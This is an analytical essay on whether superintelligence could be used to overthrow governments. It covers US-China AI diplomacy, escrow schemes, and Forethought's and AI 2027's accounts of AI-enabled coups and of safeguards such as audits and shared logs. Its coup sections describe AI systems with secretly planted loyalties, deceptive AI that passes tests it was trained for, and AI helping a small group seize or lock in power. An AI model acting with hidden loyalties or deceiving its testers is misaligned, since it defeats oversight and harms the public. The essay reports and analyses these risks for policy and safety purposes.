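Nobody knows how America could make a believable promise not to use superintelligence to overthrow a rival government. Developers can't make an AI system reliably refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A rival would have to verify that the American systems it knew about were harmless and that America had no others. Checking for others might require inspectors to track most of the large collections of chips in the country, and America would want to keep its methods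 secret from them.

Even a harmless AI could help with research that led to a dangerous weapon, which America could then use without the AI. Banning all such research would rule out much useful science. The AI could also help build a successor that wasn't guaranteed to be harmless. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to help build a successor without that guarantee, which would make it harder for people to correct an AI whose goals turned out wrong. Anyone who could lock in respect for sovereignty this way could also lock in much worse goals.

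For subversion, the dual-use problem is probably the hardest of these. A system that can't design a missile could still be a good doctor or accountant, but a plotter needs an AI that can understand people, persuade them and plan ahead, and so does a diplomat or a sales department. The plotter could also divide the work, having one copy summarise a railway union's grievances and another write a friendly letter to a colonel, without asking either to overthrow a government. An AI that refused every such request would be of little use.

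### Rules, people and access

Patell and Guest also suggest measures that America could start now, in the hope that several weak ones together would reassure a rival. One is to write respect for sovereignty into *model specs*, the documents that set out how developers intend their AI to behave. The wording could come from pledges America has already made in the United Nations Charter and the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China.

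The choice between the Charter and the communiqué would matter a good deal to Beijing. The Charter bars states from using force against one another's political independence, while the communiqué also endorses non-interference in other states' internal affairs, which covers subversion. But interference is hard to define. In 1986 the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention, so a campaign that only persuaded people might not count. An AI that followed the communiqué strictly might also refuse to help a Chinese dissident write a pamphlet, which many Americans would find shameful.

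A clause in a model spec would be some evidence of good intentions even if the government could get around it. To make evasion harder, Patell and Guest propose audits whenever anyone removes the safeguards, and strict limits on who can use an unrestricted model. These measures would cover subversion better than most of their others, since a plot would need an unrestricted model. But a few people might be enough to run the plot, and the president could authorise them to use the model.

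Patell and Guest accept that appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty is a weaker measure, because foreigners may not notice the record and power may change the officials. It probably works best for generals and ministers, whose speeches Chinese analysts can read, and less well for the officers who would run a secret campaign of subversion, most of whom are unknown to the public.

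Other proposals would give Congress more control. America could require wider reporting of AI-derived weapons developed under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's protocols for its most sensitive secrets, and declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. This might alarm rivals by suggesting that they were close to completion. Congress could also insist on debating a first strike. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress before members of the armed forces entered combat expected to last more than a week. That rule might not cover an AI-enabled strike, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours, and it wouldn't cover subversion, which isn't combat.

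Patell and Guest come closest to subversion when they discuss covert action, which American law defines as activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" when the government intends to hide its role. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees of Congress before an operation begins. But in extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight senior members, and if he gives no notice beforehand, he only has to explain himself "in a timely fashion". Most of Congress could remain uninformed indefinitely. Patell and Guest suggest setting a firm deadline and abolishing a provision that lets the president renew the restriction after 180 days.

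These changes might restrain a president, but they would do less to reassure a rival. The briefings are secret, so Chinese officials couldn't tell whether they had taken place. Congress might also support the plan, just as it funded the CIA's secret war in Afghanistan in the 1980s.

### Leaving a deposit

The more speculative measures would penalize America for breaking its promise. In an *escrow* arrangement, America would hand something valuable to an independent third party and forfeit it by breaking the promise. America could wait to get its deposit back and then attack, so Patell and Guest look for something it could leave indefinitely and still use. Their best candidate is AI chips in a country that America doesn't control. American companies could run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if America broke its word.

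A deposit large enough to deter a dominant state might be too large for any American government to accept. The dominant state might also take the deposit back by force, unless the host destroyed it first. If the dominant state could quietly overthrow governments, it might overthrow the host's government too.

Escrow is much less suited to subversion than to attack, because the third party has to decide who was responsible. Suppose it catches a guilty America with probability $d$ and wrongly blames an innocent one with probability $f$. An aggressive state with $V_D=100$ will hold back only if the deposit $m$ satisfies

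$$100-dm\le -fm,\quad\text{or}\quad m\ge\frac{100}{d-f}$$

For a missile attack, $d$ might be 0.95 and $f$ 0.01. A deposit of about 106 is enough, and a restrained America expects to lose only about 1 through a mistake. For an uprising, $d$ might be 0.3 and $f$ 0.1. The deposit has to be 500, and even a restrained America would refuse, because it would expect to lose 50 through mistakes, more than the 20 it would lose from a preventive war. These probabilities are guesses, and the real ones might be worse, because a government facing genuine protests would have a strong motive to blame America and demand that it forfeit the deposit.

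Patell and Guest describe two other mechanisms with a similar limitation. *Active shields* are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. *Automatic degradation* would shut down important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. Both depend on recognising an attack, which is hard even with missiles, and no sensor can detect that a foreign AI led a general to change their mind.

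### Balance, or no superintelligence

These difficulties make it attractive to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI capabilities balanced between states, and Katzke and Futerman want nobody to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of deliberately building trust, though they don't claim that restraint is the best strategy.

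A balance would let China rely on its own strength instead of on an American promise. But America would have to give up a lead it has worked hard to keep and is still defending. It stepped up its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times article on the meeting. Limits built into AI chips might one day let other states verify that a leading state is holding back, but that technology could take several years to develop.

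A balance is less certain to prevent subversion. America and the Soviet Union were roughly matched for much of the Cold War, yet they carried out the 117 election interventions that Levin counted. Nearly all the targets were weaker countries, so a balance may protect the two rivals from each other but leave other countries exposed.

An agreement not to build superintelligence would also be easier to check than a promise about how to use it. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden data centres, but they wouldn't have to find out what every model would do if asked. States could still use present-day AI for subversion, as somebody did against Iran in 2025, but they would lack the abilities that make the threat to a great power plausible.

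A ban on superintelligence has little official support in Washington. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants one, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. China calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

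Officials had already held a first exchange in September, led by Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, the two sides later set the next round for 27 November. The article appeared before that date, so it doesn't confirm that the round took place.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

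Even a binding version would permit a bloodless overthrow if a human ordered it, though it might offer some protection against tampering with an army's software.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists the aims that Bessent set out for the dialogue on 10 November: comparing ways to test advanced models before release, keeping human judgement in command, and alerting each other to serious incidents. Non-interference isn't among them, though officials may have raised it privately.

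It is also missing from the declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen. The text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. It affirms that nuclear war must never be fought and calls "the principle of state consent" and the immunity of state officials paramount. But the passage on consent and immunity is a complaint about the International Criminal Court, and America had seized Maduro only ten months earlier.

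The incident channel may be the most useful result. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that AI agents found inside its infrastructure weren't part of a deliberate attack. If the agents had run away, the country they came from could hand over their instructions and records and help shut them down.

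During an uprising, the United States could do little more through the channel than deny involvement, and it would do that whether or not it was responsible. Opening its computer records might make the denial more convincing, but Chinese officials would have to believe they had seen all of them. A treaty could in principle require such access, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, thinks any kind of AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

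## Use against the holder's own government, and whether the result would last

A superintelligence that could bring down the government in Beijing could probably bring down the one in Washington too, and some of the work would be easier at home. A foreign power has to find out which colonels matter, get messages past a censor, and persuade officers to trust promises it may not keep. An American president or AI executive could find out which colonels matter by asking, and could credibly offer them jobs in the next government. America's nuclear weapons would not protect the government, since it could not sensibly use them against a coup in its own capital.

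A democracy could own a superintelligence while a handful of officials or executives decided what it did, because individual people would give it instructions. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, think such a group could seize power even in an established democracy. Coups are rare in those countries because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so the people whose help a plotter needs will probably refuse. The report describes three ways AI could make their help unnecessary.

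### Doing without accomplices

The simplest method is to give the work of soldiers and officials to AI systems that openly obey one person. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, tension with a rival power leads an army to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he should be able to command the robots. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

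In AXRP's August 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would go against the spirit of the American constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. A president with such an army might never have to shoot anyone. He could ignore the courts and Congress a little more each month, and when protesters gathered, drones would make them go home. There would be no armed people who could refuse orders, as there were in Leipzig and Lisbon. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

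A plotter without a president's authority, such as an AI company executive, could instead make AI systems secretly loyal to him, though researchers have so far built only crude versions of such hidden loyalties. Once AI systems do most of the research, he could plant one without help from engineers who might talk. Davidson thinks the fear of discovery might still deter him, because somebody could find a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model, and expose the plot. A president who openly demands obedience would not face this risk of exposure.

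The third way is to have exclusive access to an AI with superhuman skill at strategy, hacking or weapons design. In the past, a ruler who wanted that much expert help had to hire people, who could resign or warn his opponents. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. In another of its scenarios, a head of state has sole use of such a workforce. He wins landslide elections, prosecutes opponents selectively, stages a cyberattack and blames it on a foreign power to claim emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature. Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal machines in the army, and thinks its most obvious use would be to get advice on how to put them there.

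The plotter wouldn't need to control every military AI system. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that a coup would be hard if the military's AI systems were as diverse as people are. Davidson replied that if 10 percent were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10 percent would be enough. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that military AI could stay out of ambiguous crises and leave them to the human army. This protection works only if the human army is still strong enough to stop any AI systems that don't stay out.

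### Davidson's one in ten

Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States is, Davidson said 10 percent, but called the number "very made up". It is about the same as his figure for AI itself taking over. He considers some of the conditions fairly likely, such as a very small number of companies building superintelligence with few effective checks on their chief executives. Others seem less likely than not. An executive might never be willing to do something as extreme as planting a hidden loyalty, and the plan might not work. If two such steps have a 40 percent chance each, the chance of both is

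$$0.4\times0.4=0.16$$

and the remaining conditions bring it down to roughly 10 percent. As he talked this through, Davidson wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a president and a company are separate routes to the same result. If each had a 10 percent chance of succeeding, independently of the other, the chance of at least one coup would be 19 percent.

He gave no number for China or Russia but thinks the risk there is very large because their rulers have already removed most checks on their power. In China, the result might look more like a leader no longer needing his own party than like a coup.

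Filan's best objection was that a hidden loyalty should frighten the person who plants it. An executive who has taught an AI to conceal its loyalties should wonder whether it is also deceiving him. Even if he is 95 percent sure that it isn't, he is taking a one-in-20 chance of giving the AI control of the world, and he probably has a very comfortable life to lose. Davidson answered that it is much easier for researchers to teach an AI to pass particular tests than for the AI to work out by itself how to pass tests it has never seen. The company could therefore check the AI with tests it had kept back. He also thinks that a company willing to sell an AI everywhere has already accepted most of this risk.

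But he accepted part of the objection. A plotter would want to get his AI into the army before competitors did, and an executive who seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate to do that. So the objection is more reassuring about cautious executives than reckless ones.

Davidson also sees a practical problem for plots by a company. An army would use hundreds of specialised AI systems in many kinds of equipment. The company's general-purpose model would have to help design them so that the company could control them all, while military contractors looked for this kind of tampering. He thinks this might be impossible.

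### The Oversight Committee

*AI 2027* gives the fullest account of the people who might face this temptation. In its scenario, someone tells the *New York Times* in October 2027 that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against the company. The White House, already worried that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, puts government officials on a joint management body, the Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to slow down.

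The slowdown lets DeepCent start to catch up. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to effectively shut down the projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell it most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. In return, the leaders of the other companies get a place in the new structure. The committee ends up with five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

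Some of these people fantasise about taking over the world. A few are held back by scruples. Others would do it, but fear that their allies would lose their nerve or that the AI would betray them. The committee then adopts two rules. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, can also read the logs of every conversation anyone has with the AI, so if a member asked it how to get rid of a colleague, that colleague could read the request.

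The second rule soon matters, because the AI could be the world's best campaign adviser in the 2028 election. The members support different candidates, and none of them can consult it secretly. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because any of them could go to the press.

The logs are a much better defence against a lone plotter than against a large group. Suppose the committee has 15 members, and each member outside a plot has a 10 percent chance of noticing it in the logs and exposing it. If one member plots alone, the chance that at least one of the other 14 exposes him is

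$$1-0.9^{14}\approx0.77$$

If ten members plot, only five are left to object, and the chance falls to 41 percent. If all 15 do, no one is left to object, because only committee members can read the logs. The 10 percent figure is invented, but the arrangement protects the members from one another better than it protects the public from the committee.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't expect the committee's power to last. Voters would eventually realise how much power it had and demand it back. Members who wanted to share power could appeal to Congress, and if the committee was divided, neither faction would have the AI to itself. But other members might want to keep their power, or fear what a superintelligent investigator would discover about how they got it. The AI could also offer them "the most convenient path to power in history", perhaps a nonviolent plan with almost no risk of failure,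 like the one it uses in China. It might manage public opinion so well that elections continued but always produced the result the committee wanted.

The temptation claim also applies at home. A member who would never order soldiers to fire on Congress might accept a plan in which nobody gets hurt and the people removed from power keep their pensions. Bloodshed also alerts everyone that something has gone badly wrong. When troops shoot at protesters, a wavering official or officer has an obvious moment to refuse, but a takeover made of small, arguably legal steps may never provide such a moment.

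In the scenario, this struggle is most likely over by 2028, about two years before the coup in China. The Chinese government might therefore fall to a country that still held elections but was no longer really a democracy.

### Safeguards

Forethought proposes many protections and is open about how they could fail. These are the main ones for armies and AI companies:

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Weak point |
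|---|---|---|
| Train AI systems to obey the law | A leader ordering them to help with a coup | The law may be unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis |
| Require several officials to approve orders to large robot forces | One person commanding enough force to seize power | Commanders may find it too slow, and the officials may agree with each other |
| Never let autonomous weapons fire on the country's own citizens | A ruler using them against protesters | The country still needs a human army for real insurrections |
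| Have outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties | A company secretly controlling the army | The auditors may have weaker AI than the company or too little access |
| Share powerful AI with the legislature, regulators and all major parties | One faction having the only good strategist | Wider access makes theft and misuse more likely |

Davidson suggests having two companies supply the army, so that one company's AI could drive a robot while the other's could switch it off. He also suggests requiring each company to deposit a copy of every model with a trusted outside body. A plotter would then know that he couldn't delete the evidence, and that investigators could examine it years later with better tools.

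A leader strong enough to seize power may also be strong enough to remove the safeguards first. Forethought accepts this but thinks the safeguards would still help. A president can't unilaterally rewrite a contract with an AI company, and an attempt to abolish an audit would alert other powerful people while they could still resist. Many leaders would also seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so it helps to deny them one. The best time to agree on rules is now, because nobody yet knows who will be able to break them.

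Machines that always uphold the law could also cause trouble. Filan pointed out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally, and asked whether law-abiding AI would make every such break impossible. Davidson had no ready answer. He thinks automating an army means deciding in advance which side it will take if, say, California tries to secede. Today, soldiers would decide at the time. Leaving the decision to a court doesn't fully solve the problem, because the judges could stage a coup if the machines always obeyed them.

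### What the race does to the safeguards

Most of these protections depend on having several AI companies and a fair number of people who know what their systems can do. A government racing a rival has reasons to reduce both. It may merge its AI projects to pool their chips and make their secrets harder to steal, as the President does in *AI 2027*. Forethought warns that a single project would leave nobody with comparable AI to check its models for hidden loyalties. The project would also have less reason to share its best systems, because it would have no competitors.

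Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project could improve on the current situation, because so little constrains AI companies or the president. He would still prefer several companies under strict regulation.

Secrecy has a similar effect. A plan to turn Chinese officers against their government works only if very few people know about it, so the US government would have to hide it from most of Congress as well as from China. The few who knew would have the system, the methods and the habit of working unobserved. They could also answer anyone who objected to a rushed deployment by saying that China was only three months behind.

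A coup at home could also make the United States more dangerous to other countries. Davidson thinks the country is unlikely to use AI to dominate the world as long as power at home remains divided, because many of the groups that share power value trade, allies and democracy. A dictator could overrule them. Chinese leaders therefore have another reason to doubt American promises, because a coup, like an election, could replace the people who have to keep them.

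Slowing the race would weaken the case for secrecy and mergers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a later proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that relies on a joint AI regulatory regime.

### What happened after earlier overthrows

If the holder's own government survives all this and brings down its rival, it has to live with what follows, and the historical record is discouraging.

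The political scientist Alexander Downes collected 120 cases between 1816 and 2011 in which a foreign power removed another country's leader. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), he finds that such interventions make civil war more likely. Roughly a third of the countries had a civil war within ten years. Leaders installed by foreign powers were also more likely to lose power violently, and relations between the two countries didn't reliably improve.

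Downes gives two main reasons. The first is that an overthrow can break up the old army and send thousands of armed men home with a grievance, as happened in Iraq in 2003. The second is that the new leader has to please both his foreign sponsor and his own people. They usually want different things, so he risks a rebellion if he obeys the sponsor and retaliation from the sponsor if he doesn't. Bengal after the Battle of Plassey is an early example. The East India Company soon grew dissatisfied with Mir Jafar, the ruler it had installed, and in 1760 replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who was at war with the Company within three years.

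Goran Peic and Dan Reiter (2011) studied civil wars between 1920 and 2004 and found that foreign-imposed regime change was most likely to lead to civil war when it followed a military defeat and replaced a country's institutions as well as its leader. A bloodless overthrow might avoid the first danger, because the army and ministries would still be in place if the generals changed sides. But ending the Communist Party's rule would mean replacing China's institutions, so the second danger would remain.

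Guatemala shows how badly things can go after an overthrow that kills few people. In June 1954 the CIA sent in a few hundred exiles and used a radio station to make them sound like a large army. Guatemala's officers, who feared an American invasion, refused to fight for President Jacobo Árbenz, and he resigned. An assassin killed his American-backed successor three years later. A civil war began in 1960 and lasted 36 years, and a truth commission estimated that more than 200,000 people died or disappeared. The coup wasn't the only cause of the war, but nearly all the deaths it contributed to came after Árbenz resigned.

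Democracy doesn't usually follow either. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Downes and Jonathan Monten examined 70 foreign-imposed regime changes in the twentieth century. Removing a dictator did little by itself to bring democracy. Sponsoring elections and building democratic institutions helped only in countries that were already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan had all of these advantages.

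China has some of the favorable conditions. It is much richer than most countries where foreigners have imposed a government, and more than 90 percent of its people are Han Chinese. But it has almost no experience of national elections, and no foreign power has ever overthrown the government of a country with 1.4 billion people, so the average of past cases is a weak guide. Foreign powers also tend to intervene in countries that are already in trouble, where some of the later wars might have happened anyway. Downes and Monten try to allow for this, but nobody can observe what would have happened in those countries without the intervention.

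An elected Chinese government would probably still have to please both its voters and the US government, which might want opposite things on Taiwan or AI. If the United States accepted the voters' decision, it might face another rival. If it used its superintelligence to change that decision, China would not be a democracy even though it held elections.

### Could AI make the new order permanent?

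Before he co-wrote the coup report, Finnveden wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper argues that AI could make a political order last, because institutions run by artificial general intelligence could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It claims only that this would be technically possible and doesn't predict that anyone will do it.

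According to this argument, AI could remove the usual causes of regime change. Rulers die, and their successors want something else. An AI doesn't age, and an institution could store exact copies of it in many places. If one copy's goals began to drift, the others could detect the change and restore the original. Constitutions become unclear as the world changes, but an AI that understood what the founders had wanted could keep applying their wishes to new cases. Regimes also fall when soldiers and officials stop cooperating, but AI systems could do their jobs. A regime with enough military and economic power could then hold off any remaining rivals.

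The scale of the claim is easier to see as a yearly risk. If a regime has the same chance $h$ of falling every year, the chance that it survives for $T$ years is

$$(1-h)^T$$

Downes's one-in-three chance of civil war over ten years is about 4 percent a year. Governments sometimes win civil wars, but a regime that did have a 4 percent yearly risk of falling would have only an even chance of lasting 17 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million, which is more than 50,000 times lower, and stay that low through every future technology and conflict.

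How plausible this is depends first on whether the regime still needs its people. Davidson says a military government in Ghana had to return power to a more democratic one because discontent was widespread and the country couldn't function without the cooperation of people outside the government. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace many of those people. Forethought adds that a government funded by taxes from AI companies, like one funded by oil, would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous. All the regimes Downes studied needed human soldiers and taxpayers, so his evidence isn't enough to tell what would happen without them.

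Permanence also requires the AI to remain loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that people can give an AI the goals they intend and that it will keep them. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) praises the scenario but is much more pessimistic, saying that "it currently looks like paths through superintelligence are doomed". If the system pursues its own goals, the new order might still last a million years, but no government would have chosen it.

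If superintelligence makes governments easy to overthrow, the new government in Beijing would be as exposed as the old one, and so would the government in Washington. They would be safe only if nobody else could get a comparable system. A lasting order would therefore require a near-monopoly on superintelligence, which is far more than overthrowing one rival requires.

Which evidence applies may depend on timing. In *AI 2027* the coup comes in about 2030, when robots are commonplace and AI does much of the work of government, so the conditions for a very long-lasting order are largely in place. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the quick use of a short lead, which would come much earlier. The new government in Beijing would then still depend on millions of Chinese officials, soldiers and workers, as the governments in Downes's data depended on theirs, and some of those people would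 want to know who had installed it.
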